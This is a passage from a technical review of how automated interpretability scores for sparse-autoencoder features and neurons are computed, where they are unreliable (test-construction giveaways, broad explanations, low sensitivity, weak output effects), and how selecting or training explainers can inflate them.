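| Simulation | 38% / 39% | 50% / 47% | 5% / 5% | 4% / 5% | 2% / 3% |
| Detection | 60% / 46% | 20% / 17% | 11% / 9% | 8% / 13% | 1% / 15% |
| Fuzzing | 48% / 29% | 11% / 8% | 11% / 6% | 29% / 57% | 0% / 0% |
| Purity | 24% / 23% | 63% / 62% | 7% / 9% | 7% / 5% | 0% / 1% |

On both models, the four pipeline choices together affected every score more than the SAE design did. If one paper reports an average of 0.70 for a new design, and another, using different texts and a different explainer, reports 0.65 for an older one, the gap could easily come from the pipeline.

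If the three SAE designs are about equally interpretable, even perfect scores would differ little between them, so the small share of variation due to design doesn't by itself count against the scores. The blinded human ratings from 2024 also differed little between designs. Researchers can remove much of the variation in the table from a comparison of two designs by scoring both with the same texts and explainer.

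However, the ranking of the two designs depended on the score, so a paper that reported only one score could have favoured either design. On Pythia, the standard SAE beat Matryoshka on simulation, 0.76 to 0.60, but Matryoshka was slightly ahead on detection, 0.68 to 0.66, and the two tied on fuzzing.

These results come from only one scorer, one layer of each model, and between 100 and 267 features per condition. The team tested only reliability, so even a score that passed might not measure whether people understand a feature.

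### Scoring without reading the explanation

A test can be reliable even when its items reveal the answers. This has happened in natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) describes a simple classifier that did well on such tests without seeing the first sentence. It could do so because the crowdworkers who wrote the second sentences had habits that hinted at the answer, such as adding a purpose ("to help provide for her family") when they wanted a sentence that neither followed nor contradicted.

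Chen looked for similar giveaways in the tests for explanations. Chen defines an explanation-free rule as one that can use only how a program put the test item together: the positions of the tokens, which tokens are marked, and which text each token belongs to. It can't use the explanation or the words of the text. If such a rule scores as high as a language model, the level of the model's score is not evidence that the explanation is good.

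The largest test used fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random features of a GPT-2 dictionary. Each of the 1,001 stored runs normally has 20 activating texts and five non-activating ones, and the scorer has to say whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Neuronpedia describes the non-activating texts as having random tokens marked in "the same proportion" as the activating ones, but the code works slightly differently. It counts all the active tokens in the activating texts, rounds the average per text up, and marks that many tokens in each non-activating text. In an activating text, however, it marks only tokens with an activation of at least 0.3 times the highest in that text.

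Suppose each activating text has one token with an activation of 10 and two with an activation of 2. Each non-activating text gets three marks because three tokens are active, but each activating text gets only one mark because only its strongest token passes the threshold. Anyone who notices this can sort the texts by counting marks. In the real runs, the non-activating texts had 3.6 marks on average and the activating texts had 1.9.

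Chen's rule is to answer "no" when a text has exactly the number of marks the code gives to non-activating texts, and "yes" otherwise. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models given the explanations.

Chen gave the rule an advantage in this comparison by supplying the number of marks in the non-activating texts. A version without this information assumes that the highest mark count in a run belongs to the non-activating texts, and it scored 0.905. Chen had found this version after seeing the data, so the fair test was on 500 new features, with the rule fixed in advance. It scored 0.902 on these, against 0.844 for the language models. On Gemma-2-2B, only 27 stored runs were available, and the result (0.837 against 0.794) was too uncertain to show which was better.

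Neuronpedia stores the scorers' answers but not their marks, so Chen reconstructed the marks. A version of the scoring code that Neuronpedia uses produced the same marks as Chen's on every item. It also reproduced the stored order of the items in all 2,030 runs used in the study, which is good evidence that the reconstruction is right.

EleutherAI's current software has a different giveaway. In 32-token texts, it always marks the 25th token when the text is non-activating, while only 4.3% of activating texts have a mark there. A rule that checks only whether this token is marked reached 0.978 on items Chen built with a reimplementation of the code. SAEBench's detection items have no marks, so none of these rules can work on them.

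### Giveaways in position and order

Neuronpedia cuts its stored GPT-2 texts to 17 tokens around the point of strongest activation. As a result, 91.3% of the activating texts peak on the ninth token. Anyone who uses these texts for simulation can predict 1 for the ninth token and 0 for the others without knowing anything about the feature. That prediction had an average correlation of 0.732 with the real activations.

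It is easy to see why the correlation is so high. Take 20 activating texts with an activation of 8 on the ninth token and 0 elsewhere, plus five texts with no activation. The prediction marks 25 of the 425 tokens as active and is right about 20 of them, so the correlation is

$$r = \frac{425 \times 20 - 20 \times 25}{\sqrt{20 \times 405 \times 25 \times 400}} \approx 0.89$$

The real figure is lower because activations vary in strength and often spread over several tokens.

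The neuron data that OpenAI released in 2023 lists the five texts with the strongest activations first, followed by random ones, so the order reveals which texts activate the neuron most. Predicting 1 for every token of the first five texts and 0 for the rest gave an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, while GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160. GPT-4 did not see the order of the texts, so it could not have exploited this. The result shows how much of a simulation score can come from knowing which texts are active, without knowing which tokens are.

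An explanation such as "legal contracts" may earn this kind of credit honestly. But a single correlation does not show how much of the score comes from picking the right texts and how much from picking the right tokens. Chen separates the two parts:

$$r = r_{\text{text}}\sqrt{u\,\hat u} + r_{\text{token}}\sqrt{(1-u)(1-\hat u)}$$

$r_{\text{text}}$ is the correlation between each text's average activation and its average prediction. $r_{\text{token}}$ is the correlation between the real and predicted deviations of each token from its text's average. $u$ and $\hat u$ are the shares of the variance in the real and predicted activations, respectively, that come from differences between texts. On OpenAI's neurons, the commercial model Jev scored 0.197, 0.037 more than GPT-4, but only 0.010 of that lead came from predicting tokens better within a text.

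### The shuffled-explanation control

To test whether a scorer can use explanations when position doesn't reveal the answer, Chen built new test items for 49 GPT-2 features. Each feature had about ten texts of 64 tokens, and roughly half of them activated it, with the strongest activation at a random position. On these items, predicting the middle token gave a correlation of 0.003.

Jev scored each feature with its own explanation, then with one that Chen had shuffled in from elsewhere in the set. Jev's average correlation was 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with the shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, scored 0.194 and 0.019. Both models therefore used the explanations, and Jev's score came mostly from picking the right tokens within a text. Jev's score was also higher than the 0.166 possible from knowing each text's average activation perfectly, but the difference was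 not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

Shuffling the explanations is a more direct test than comparing the scorer with explanation-free rules. A scorer that relies on the explanations and ignores the marks might still get only 0.838 because some explanations are vague, and so lose to a rule that exploits the marks. Chen therefore sets a strict standard, treating a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats the best explanation-free rule with the right explanation and doesn't beat it with a shuffled one. When Paulo and colleagues gave features randomly chosen explanations in 2024, the scores fell almost to chance, so their scorer can't have been relying mainly on the marks.

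### Whether the giveaways changed any results

Chen also tested whether the stored scorers had used the giveaways. Neither of the two main scorers seemed to count marks, but Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted activating texts 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark. The difference for Llama 3.1 70B was only 3.6 points, which could be chance. If Gemini accepted fewer of these texts because they were harder to judge, Llama should have had more trouble with them too.

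As a stronger test, Chen removed the giveaways by giving each non-activating text the same pattern of marks as one of the activating texts. This lowered the mark-counting rule's score to 0.499, no better than guessing. Llama 3.1 70B, rerun on the old and new items, scored almost the same on both (the change was −0.001, with an interval from −0.005 to 0.003), so its score of about 0.86 had not depended on the marks. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the scorer that might have lost points, but it could not be rerun because its provider had shut it down. A substitute, Gemma 3 27B, scored slightly higher without the giveaways, though a quarter of its replies were unusable.

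Chen found no evidence that published comparisons are wrong. Paulo and colleagues had reported a fuzzing score 0.03 higher for a 131,000-feature dictionary than for a 16,000-feature one. Matching the marks changed the gap between these dictionaries by only 0.004. This is limited reassurance, because the Llama scorer had not reproduced the published gap. Its score for the larger dictionary was slightly lower, and the interval for the difference included zero.

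The ranking of individual features also seemed to stay similar. Jev's scores on the centred Neuronpedia texts had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on the new texts, and 0.51 with the scores of the middle-token prediction. Under a rule fixed in advance, these correlations did not count as evidence that the giveaway had distorted the ranking. It is unclear whether the test could have detected a distortion. When Chen planted a giveaway, the test never flagged a distortion, but the planted giveaway had hardly changed the ranking.

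Jev's average score did differ, at 0.478 on the Neuronpedia texts and 0.331 on the new ones, but the giveaway did not cause the difference. The new texts were also longer, and when Chen varied length and centring separately, short texts raised the score by 0.084 and centring lowered it by 0.006.

A scorer trained on such items could learn to depend on them. Chen trained a small network to predict activations on the Neuronpedia texts, and it scored 0.526. The same network scored 0.438, or 83% as much, when trained without explanations.

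### Why a stability test misses a constant giveaway

If Neuronpedia replaced its language models with the mark-counting rule, rewording every explanation or having a different model write them would not change the scores, because the rule never uses the explanation. The features would keep their order, and the ICC across wordings and across explainers would be 1. The rule would therefore have outperformed all four real scorers in the tests by van der Ben and colleagues, despite being useless for judging explanations.

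The ICC compares variation between features with variation between conditions. A giveaway present in every condition raises the scores in all of them without adding variation between conditions. High agreement across wordings is therefore to be expected whether the scorer understands the explanation or ignores it. Telling the two apart requires changing the explanation's meaning, as the shuffled control does.

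The control can't replace the stability test either, because it compares averages over many features. A scorer could do far better on average with the right explanations even if its scores for individual features changed with every draw.

### Checks before trusting a score

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with several random draws, which is the easiest variation to test, and reporting the ICC and the top-$k$ lift. They treat an ICC below 0.5 or a lift below 2 as a reason for caution. None of the four scores in their experiment reached an ICC of 0.5 across draws. They also ask researchers to report in every paper which texts they used, how they chose the activating examples, how many draws they made, and the explainer's name and version. Papers on topic models had already left out such details, which made their coherence scores hard to compare.

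Chen recommends reporting the score of the best rule that doesn't use the explanation next to every score, cutting texts so that the peak can fall anywhere, and giving non-activating texts the same distribution of marks as activating ones. For simulation, papers should also report how well the predictions work within each text. Recomputing activations on short texts requires restoring the special token that marks the start of a text. Restoring it raised the median correlation between GPT-2 activations on the stored texts and those on Neuronpedia from 0.08 to 0.98.

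Most of these checks need only a few lines of code. The shuffled control requires a second round of scoring, but a random sample of a few hundred features would usually be enough.

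## What an explanation can miss while still predicting activations

If a scorer passes the shuffled-explanation control, it is using the explanation, at least on the texts chosen for the test. The explanation may still be wrong about other texts and mislead a person about when the feature is active. Even if it is right about every text, it may leave out how the feature affects the model's output, so a person who understands it could still fail to change the model's behaviour with it.

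### Patterns that belong to the text collection

Human readers had this problem before language models wrote explanations. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. The sentences that activated a neuron most strongly often seemed to share one simple concept, but in sentences from another collection, the same neuron could seem to encode something else. They found about 2.5 patterns per neuron across four collections. They included random sentences as a baseline because people can see patterns in sentences that have nothing in common.

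Part of the cause is that any text collection covers only a narrow range of possible English. Suppose a neuron responds to instructions. In a collection of recipes, the sentences that activate it most would be about chopping and frying, and a reader would call it a cooking neuron. The other part is that similar sentences have similar activations in BERT, so the few sentences furthest along any direction may resemble each other in ways that have little to do with that direction.

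The illusion also appeared for combinations of neurons, so replacing neurons with SAE directions doesn't automatically remove it. A mild example is the Pythia feature that seemed to be about bacteria in three collections and computer viruses in the fourth.

An automated score won't reveal the illusion if the explainer and the scorer both work with texts from the same collection. A human rating won't either, because the reader sees the same pattern as the explainer. The score and the rating would both be high even though the explanation is wrong about the neuron. Using only the strongest examples adds to the risk, since people found intruders less often at weak activations.

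### Explanations that are too broad and too narrow at once

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's highest-scoring explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They drew 300 at random from the roughly 1,700 with a simulation score of at least 0.8. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each into a sentence. Over 95% of these sentences passed a manual check. The team also searched a large corpus for words that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether they fit the explanation.

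Only 64% of the texts that fit an explanation activated the neuron (the precision), and 50% of the activating texts fit the explanation (the recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with random neurons. The explanations were therefore informative, but a person who relied on them would often have been wrong. One neuron, explained as responding to days of the week, was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Another, explained as responding to colour words, was not active on "magenta".

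Huang and colleagues use a simple case to show how such explanations can have high simulation scores. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The simulation test has five texts with the strongest activations and five random ones. If a share $q$ of all texts contain "2001", the probability that at least one random text does is

$$1-(1-q)^5 \approx 5q$$

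If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the explanation would get a perfect score about 99.5% of the time, although the neuron ignores half of the years the explanation names.

Among the 300 explanations, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1. This is only limited evidence against the score, because all 300 explanations scored between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect over such a narrow range. The test was also strict, because it counted any activation above zero as much as a strong one. For a reader who cares only about strong activations, the explanations are probably more accurate than the recall of 50% suggests.

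Some explanations were also too vague to be clearly right or wrong. More than 30% of the explanations in the full 2023 set contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only pizza ingredients, and whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. A scorer may predict the activations well using one reading of an explanation. A person who reads it differently will make different predictions, and the score does not reflect that difference.

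### Formulas that hardly notice a broad explanation

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines the formulas behind the scores. Almost all of them compare two lists: the neuron's activation on each input, and whether each input fits the explanation. In the paper's example, a neuron is active on pets, and the test set contains two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanation "animal" has perfect recall because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal, and "dog" has perfect precision because every dog activates it. A formula that uses only recall or only precision therefore can't identify "pet" as the best explanation.

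Two tests check whether 18 scoring formulas penalize explanations that are too narrow or too broad. The missing-labels test starts with a correct explanation and randomly removes half of the inputs that fit it. The extra-labels test adds random inputs until twice as many fit. A formula passes if the score drops by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons on both tests.

The table shows this for a feature active in one text in a thousand. The correct explanation would score 1 on every row.

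| Formula | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.9990 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Balanced accuracy hardly changes in the right-hand column because the false alarms are a tiny share of the inactive texts. If the feature is active in a share $p$ of texts, the broad explanation accepts every activating text and wrongly accepts a share $p/(1-p)$ of the others, so

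$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 + \left(1 - \frac{p}{1-p}\right)\right] = 1 - \frac{p}{2(1-p)}$$

With $p = 0.001$, the explanation loses only 0.0005, although half of the texts that fit it don't activate the feature. SAE features are designed to activate rarely, so this case is typical.

In experiments on image and language models, F1, correlation and three other formulas passed both tests, while recall, accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUC failed. The tests used labels known to be correct, so passing them is only a minimum requirement. Replacing the random extra labels with real broader categories gave nearly identical results.

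A better formula doesn't help if the explanation's errors don't show up in the sampled inputs. Correlation passed the extra-labels test when the team drew inputs evenly from the whole dataset, but failed it with the 2023 mixture of strongly activating and random texts. The team also used neurons with a known function, such as the output units of an image classifier, to test how well each formula ranked correct explanations above wrong ones. Correlation scored 0.88 out of 1 with even sampling and 0.66 with the mixture.

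Detection with random non-activating texts has the same weakness. Using F1 instead of accuracy would hardly help, because those texts almost never fit even a broad explanation.

*FADE* gives evidence of this problem in real explanations. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, explanations in the top 10% by simulation score had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than average, and their purity was worse. Choosing neurons by simulation score therefore slightly favoured those that also activated strongly on unrelated texts.

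*FADE* scores and detection scores also move in opposite directions as dictionaries grow. Larger dictionaries did better on detection in SAEBench, but in *FADE*, with the same explainer, clarity fell from 0.57 for 16,000 features to 0.46 for 65,000, and purity fell from 0.69 to 0.66. The two comparisons used different dictionaries, but the difference in the tests is a plausible reason. Clarity depends on whether new texts written from the explanation activate the feature. One feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". That description is enough to pick out the activating texts from random ones, but sentences about leather belts don't activate the feature.

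### Features that stay inactive on matching texts

Sometimes an explanation is reasonable, but the feature fails to activate on some texts that fit it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often a feature activates on texts similar to its known examples. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activate a feature and asked it to write new ones with the traits those texts share. The prompt contained no explanation, so a badly worded one could not affect the result. A feature's sensitivity is the share of ten new texts that activate it.

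Their main experiment used a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 features drawn at random, 2,061 had enough activating texts and stayed active when the team cut those texts short. SAEBench's automated score was at least 0.9 for 1,347 of them. Of those, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, 23 had 0.2 or less, and eight had zero.

For three of the eight, the zero may be an artefact, because the new texts began with the words that were supposed to activate the feature. With only ten texts, a feature that is active on a fifth of matching texts would still get a zero about one time in ten ($0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$). Even the 82 features are only 6% of the high scorers, so a high score was usually a good sign in this sample.

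The team also had human raters check whether the new texts matched the examples. The raters saw several activating texts and one more text, without knowing where it came from. They rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. At least one of the raters was a member of the team. The result suggests that a person who had understood the examples would have wrongly expected the feature to be active. A better explanation would help only if it captured a difference that GPT and the raters had both missed.

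Detection doesn't catch low sensitivity, where a feature stays inactive on texts that match its explanation, because its test contains hardly any such texts. Absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity.

Tian and colleagues also found disagreement in the opposite direction. Among features with a sensitivity of at least 0.8 and an automated score of 0.6 or less, most seemed to have a clear pattern. They attributed the low scores mainly to noise in the automated evaluation. They published only eight randomly chosen examples and did not run a blinded test, but this is some of the most direct evidence that features people understand can score low. Across all 2,061 features, the correlation between sensitivity and the automated score was only 0.24.

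Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in dictionaries of a million. It also fell with dictionary size in all seven SAE designs the team compared, including Matryoshka SAEs. These averages cover only fairly common features that don't need much context, because the filter removed the rest, which made up about half of the features in the smaller dictionaries and nearly four-fifths in the largest.

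### What a feature does to the output

Huang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 XL uses the neurons in the way the explanations suggest. Suppose the model completes "The year after 2000 is" with "2001", and some of its neurons are explained as representing years. The researchers record those neurons' activations on this text, then run the model on "The year after 2023 is" with the recorded values in place of the normal ones. If the neurons do represent the year, the model should now answer "2001" instead of "2024".

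The team did this for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. They ranked the neurons in each layer by the scores of their explanations for a concept and swapped the activations of the top few per cent, then of larger shares. On most tasks, these neurons had about the same effect as randomly chosen ones. They had a larger effect only for numbers.

No single neuron changed the model's answers in these tests, so it would be unfair to expect any one explanation to identify a neuron that did. But the team had much more success when they chose neurons whose activations matched the concept in the test texts. In the first layer, the top 20% of these neurons accounted for 80% of the effect. The network therefore used some neurons far more than others, and the explanations mostly failed to identify them. Someone who used the explanations to decide which neurons to edit would have done about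 as well choosing at random.

An accurate account of what activates a feature can also leave out how the feature affects the model's output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that is active mainly in texts about competition in business and finance. When they amplified it, the model wrote about war. The two topics are related, since people speak of trade wars and bidding wars, but a reader who knew only one of them would not guess the other.

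Two methods describe a feature by its effect on the model's output. One multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn activations into scores for possible next tokens, and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The other amplifies the feature on 32 random texts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. A language model then turns the list into a description. Neither method has to search a large collection for texts that activate the feature.

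To test the descriptions, the team had the model continue openings such as "I think" while amplifying one of three features. A language model then had to pick the set of continuations that matched a given description, so guessing would be right a third of the time. For one group of Gemma SAEs, descriptions based on activating texts passed this test for 49% of features, and output-based descriptions passed for 55 to 57%.

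The order reversed when the test was about what activates a feature. For neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, 86% of the descriptions based on activating texts passed, compared with 71% and 74% for the two kinds of output-based description. The test was lenient, because a description passed if five sentences written to fit it activated the neuron more on average than five neutral ones. Descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests.

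Liu and colleagues examined 215 Gemma features for which their system had found reliable descriptions of both the activating texts and the feature's effect. The two descriptions were not equivalent in meaning for 70.7% of the features. Most of these pairs were related, like a feature that is active on words about tourism and promotes place names such as Malibu and Kauai. The researchers found no clear connection for 7%, including a feature that is active on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". These percentages are rough because the two human raters often disagreed about the categories.

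*FADE*'s faithfulness score measures how far a feature can push the model towards the concept in its explanation. If $R_0$ is the share of continuations that express the concept when the feature is switched off, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any strength, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\, 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

If the share rises from 10% to 25%, the score is 0.15/0.90, or about 0.17. That is also the average for the Gemma SAE features with 16,000-feature dictionaries, while Gemma's neurons averaged about 0.01. Yet the neurons had higher average clarity than the SAE features, so texts written from an explanation can reliably activate a neuron that has almost no effect of its own on the concept. The score misses neurons that suppress a concept, so it may understate the influence of neurons.

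A low faithfulness score doesn't count against an explanation meant only to describe what activates a feature. A person may understand that explanation and predict the activations correctly. The low score matters when someone uses the explanation to predict how changing the feature will affect the model's output.

### Automated scores and steering

Steering uses features as controls. The researcher adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activations while it writes, in the hope of getting more text about the feature's concept. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of doing this and found that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs. In their benchmark, a language model rates each text from 0 to 2 for the concept ($C$), for following the instruction ($I$) and for fluency ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean:

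$$\text{steering score} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{C}+\dfrac{1}{I}+\dfrac{1}{F}}$$

If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method can't score well by writing fluent text full of the concept while ignoring the instruction.

Wang and colleagues used this score to test whether SAEs with higher automated interpretability scores also steer better. Their 90 SAEs covered three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of SAE pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. Tau was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If there were no ties, the SAE with the higher interpretability score would steer better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

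The relation depended on sparsity. Tau was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active features and −0.22 among those with about 520. Each of these groups had only 15 SAEs, and only the sparsest group's tau was clearly different from zero. Noise probably weakened the overall relation too, because the final steering scores used 100 features per SAE and five instructions per feature.

Wang and colleagues then chose features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This improved steering by 53% on average over the best existing method of choosing features by their effect on the output. After this selection, tau was about zero. They conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the features that steer most effectively. But they describe this last tau as comparing interpretability with the gain from selection. An SAE that already steered well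 could gain little and still rank among the best, so a tau near zero for the gains doesn't rule out a relation with the final steering scores.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts *AxBench*. It found that SAEs could come close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, at steering when a supervised method selected and labelled the features. Even with only the interpretability parts of the method, the chosen features had a surprisingly strong effect on the concepts in their labels. The paper also found that high sparsity may not be crucial for this kind of steering, contrary to what Wang and colleagues had reported. The poor results in *AxBench* were therefore due at least partly to the choice of features and labels. However, supervision requires examples of the concept, so this is not evidence that someone could browse a dictionary, pick a feature with a good explanation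 and steer with it.

Better descriptions can help in choosing which features to use for steering. Liu and colleagues had a language model read their descriptions of what activates each feature and what the feature promotes, then judge whether it was suitable for steering. On 500 pairs of concepts and features from *AxBench*, this filter did 23% better than no filter and 31% better than one based on an output score, averaged over stricter and looser versions of each filter.

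### Finding known and unknown concepts

Unlike steering, probing only has to detect a concept. Researchers usually do this by training a simple classifier on the activations of labelled texts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) tested whether SAE features made better inputs for such classifiers when the data were scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the test data. The features helped on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results.

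Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similarly disappointing result in March 2025. When they tried to detect harmful intent in users' messages, classifiers built on SAE features did worse on new kinds of messages than ordinary classifiers trained on the raw activations. The team gave SAE research a lower priority as a result.

These two results show that a representation can be easier to read without being a better input for a classifier. They do not show that people misunderstood the features, nor do they compare features with high and low explanation scores. A researcher with labelled examples of a concept can train a classifier directly on the activations, without a dictionary. Even the SAEs with partly frozen random weights performed close to trained ones on probing.

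SAEs are more useful when nobody has a list of concepts to start with. Tian and colleagues mention that SAEs can be used to find unexpected information in a model's activations and to explore training data and other datasets. This work depends on explanations that people understand, but a feature's weak effect on the output may not matter. Sensitivity matters a great deal. If a feature for harmful requests is active on only half of them, a researcher who uses it to count harmful requests in a dataset will miss the other half, however clear the explanation is.

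## Choosing and training explanations to raise the score

Developers can optimize explanations for a score by keeping those that score highest or by training an explainer to write more like them. In 2023, OpenAI raised scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to an explanation, then revising the explanation based on the neuron's real activations. Such revision can improve an explanation, but a score can also rise without helping readers, either because the chosen explanation scored well by chance or because explanations change in ways that help only the scorer.

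### Luck in the best score

Here is an illustrative example. An explainer writes 20 explanations of one feature, and a developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and have a reliability of 0.2, so that a fifth of their variance comes from real differences between the explanations and the rest is noise. The highest of 20 such scores lies on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. On average, only a fifth of that lead is real:

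$$\text{real lead} = 0.2 \times 1.87 \approx 0.37$$

If the explanations' scores average 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest-scoring explanation will typically score about 0.71, but it will average about 0.64 on new texts.

| Explanations to choose from | Winner's average lead | Real part, reliability 0.2 | Real part, reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.37 | 1.49 |
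| 50 | 2.25 | 0.45 | 1.80 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 | 2.59 |

A larger pool inflates the winning score more, but it also yields a slightly better explanation, so pure noise doesn't make the choice worse than picking at random. It mainly makes the reported score misleading, which the developer can correct by scoring the winner again on fresh texts. Averaging ten independent draws before choosing would also improve the choice, raising the real lead from 0.37 to about 0.71 in the same units.

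Van der Ben and colleagues measured reliabilities near or below 0.2 across draws. Those figures come from comparing different features, so they are most relevant to lists of a dictionary's best features. Competing explanations of one feature are usually scored on the same texts, so an unusually hard set lowers all their scores together and may hardly change their order.

### Errors that repeat on fresh texts

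Testing on more texts averages out noise in the scores but not the scorer's biases. Suppose half of the variance in scores comes from how well a person could use the explanation, and the other half from something only the scorer can use, such as rare technical vocabulary. The highest-scoring of 20 explanations then gets about half of its lead from each source. It will score just as well on new texts, so a retest won't reveal the problem. If explanations that suit the scorer also tend to be harder for people to use, choosing by score can even select explanations that are worse than average for people.

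Unlike choosing among explanations, training changes what the explainer writes. The explainer may then produce kinds of explanation for which nobody has checked the score against human judgments. The same thing happened with NPMI when neural topic models produced kinds of topics on which it hadn't been checked.

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) dealt with an early version of this problem in explanations of a model's answers. It trained a model to write explanations that helped a second model, the simulator, predict those answers. The easiest way to help the simulator is to state the answer, so the method had to guard against explanations that did this. *Self-CTRL* (2026) also proposes using a simulator's success to train explanations of a model's behaviour.

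### Keeping the best of fifty explanations

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, used selection and training to explain all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-4o-mini first wrote 50 explanations for each of 2,000 neurons, and a smaller model used each explanation to simulate the neuron's activations. The team kept the explanation with the highest simulation score for each neuron and trained GPT-4o-mini on this set. The trained explainer then wrote 25 explanations for every neuron, and the team again kept the highest-scoring one.

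Choosing the highest-scoring of several explanations clearly helped in some cases. For a neuron active on fragments such as "ab" in "stab" and "LAB", one explanation listed the fragments and scored 0.86, while four others were vague phrases about technical terms, capital letters or stability and scored between 0.01 and 0.28. The average best score rose steeply over the first few explanations and then more slowly. Without training, the explainer would have needed about 150 explanations to match the trained explainer's best of 50.

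Luck accounts for little of this. When the team rescored the winning explanations for 100 neurons on fresh texts, the scores differed by only 0.04 on average. However, the fresh texts, like the old ones, were mostly those that activated the neuron most strongly, with a few random ones added, so the check could not reveal a bias towards overly broad explanations. Pilot uses of the explanations did point to this bias. Choi and colleagues report that steering, for example, needs explanations that also predict where a neuron is inactive, and they call for a score based on precision.

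The team also compared the highest-scoring automated explanations with a human expert's explanations for 100 neurons. On new texts, the automated explanations averaged 0.61 and the expert's averaged 0.55. The expert, one of the researchers, could see the score and revise each explanation to raise it, but wrote only about three per neuron. Both sets were selected or revised to raise a simulator-based score, and no readers judged them.

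The choice of simulator might have determined which explanations scored higher, because the team had trained it on explanations from a similar explainer. Choi and colleagues warn that such a simulator can learn patterns that people can't interpret, and may then give higher scores to explanations that are less clear to people. As a check, they repeated the comparison with a larger Llama model that had no such training. Both averages fell, to 0.38 and 0.34, but the automated explanations kept roughly the same relative lead. The lead therefore doesn't seem to depend on patterns the first simulator learned from that training, though the two simulators may still share other biases.

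### Training on activations, with a human check

In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an explainer that receives a feature's direction instead of example texts. It first learned to imitate explanations from Neuronpedia, then wrote six candidate explanations for each of several thousand features. For each candidate, another language model wrote four texts to fit it, and the candidate's score was the highest activation any of them produced. Over two rounds of preference training, the explainer learned to favour a high-scoring candidate over a lower-scoring one.

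Afterwards, three people each judged 50 features. For each feature, they read an explanation and two similar texts, and chose the text they expected to activate the feature. One text activated it strongly and the other didn't activate it at all. Guessing would give about 25 correct answers. The baselines were Neuronpedia's default explanations, explanations by GPT and Claude, and Activation Oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations.

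| Source of explanations | Average correct out of 50 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| SAEExplainer | 43.67 | 87% |
| Claude | 40.67 | 81% |
| GPT | 37.33 | 75% |
| Activation Oracles | 31.67 | 63% |
| Neuronpedia default | 31.00 | 62% |

SAEExplainer led Claude by nine answers out of 150. Even if all the answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 12, so this experiment can't show which is better. The lead of 38 answers over the Neuronpedia defaults is well beyond chance.

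People did not rate the explainer from before preference training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of optimisation. But that version had learned to imitate the Neuronpedia defaults, and automated tests ranked it below the later ones, so optimising the score probably made the explanations more useful to people. The optimisation was mild, with six candidates and two rounds, and the result may not hold for much heavier training.

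An explanation that covers only part of what activates the feature can still get full credit, because the score requires only one strongly activating text. "Strikes by rail workers" would score as well as "strikes" if a text about striking rail workers strongly activated the feature. The human test is lenient here too, because a reader given the narrower explanation would probably still choose a text about striking nurses over one about an air strike.

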